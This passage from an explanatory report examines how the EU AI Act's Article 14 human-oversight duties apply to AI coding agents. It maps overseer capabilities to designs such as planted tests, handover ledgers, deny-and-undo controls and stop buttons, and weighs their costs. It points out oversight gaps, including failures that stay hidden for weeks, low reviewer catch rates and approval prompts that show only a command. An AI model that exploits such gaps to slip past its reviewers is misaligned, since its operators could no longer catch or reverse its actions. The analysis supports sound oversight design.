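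The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the timetable. Under *Article 113*, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

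Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

| Overseers must be able to | Closest design | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Checks that use independent records | Some failures stay hidden for weeks |
| Remain aware that they may rely on it too much | Planted tests with feedback | Awareness may not change behaviour |
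| Interpret its output correctly | A handover with effects and evidence | The ledger's advantage over a full log remains uncertain |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Denial and an undo period | Nobody can reverse a disclosure |
| Interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt | A stop button and work in a copy | Half-finished changes to live data may be unsafe |

A combination of these designs could plausibly satisfy the article, but none of them can guarantee it. The article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum catch rate. A low catch rate would therefore not automatically break the law, although it would make it hard to argue that oversight is effective. A prompt that shows only a command seems inadequate for interpreting output, even if it has a prominent "deny" button.

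Technical standards could make this clearer, because companies that follow the Act's official standards will be presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one of these standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The European standards bodies had missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for the full set.

Responsibility for the overseer's working conditions is also divided between the system's provider and the organisation using it. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause overreliance. For example, a provider might warn users against overreliance while their employer gives them 300 decisions an hour.

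### Do these measures cost more than they save?

The case against this extra work is that companies use agents to save time. Anthropic reports that at companies that adopted auto mode, its users propose about 25% more code changes. These users may have been more productive to begin with, and more changes don't always mean more value. If the agent did cause the whole increase, a company would lose part of that benefit whenever it slowed its staff down.

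Suppose a developer practices by working without the agent for four hours a week. The company loses only the extra output the agent would have added. That is worth one hour of work, or $100, if the agent raises output by 25%, and eight hours, or $800, if it triples output. If the ten risky requests the developer approves each week have a combined expected loss of $100, weekly practice would break even at best, even if it made the developer catch every danger.

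The objection is weaker for planted tests, because they can show that a review isn't worth doing. Suppose a team member answers 200 risky prompts a week at a cost of $166. If tests show a catch rate of 5%, and those prompts therefore prevent only $100 in losses, the company could drop them and save a net $66 a week, or spend the same money on better evidence for fewer decisions. One planted request a week would cost less than a dollar of that person's time, though someone would also have to write it.

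Most of the engineering work for handovers is done once, since a program can then collect the original instruction, the exact action and the relevant records. Manual practice continues to take a lot of time, but not everyone who uses an agent needs it. The shop could have two people practise restoring the database and tracing its dependencies, and send the difficult requests to them.
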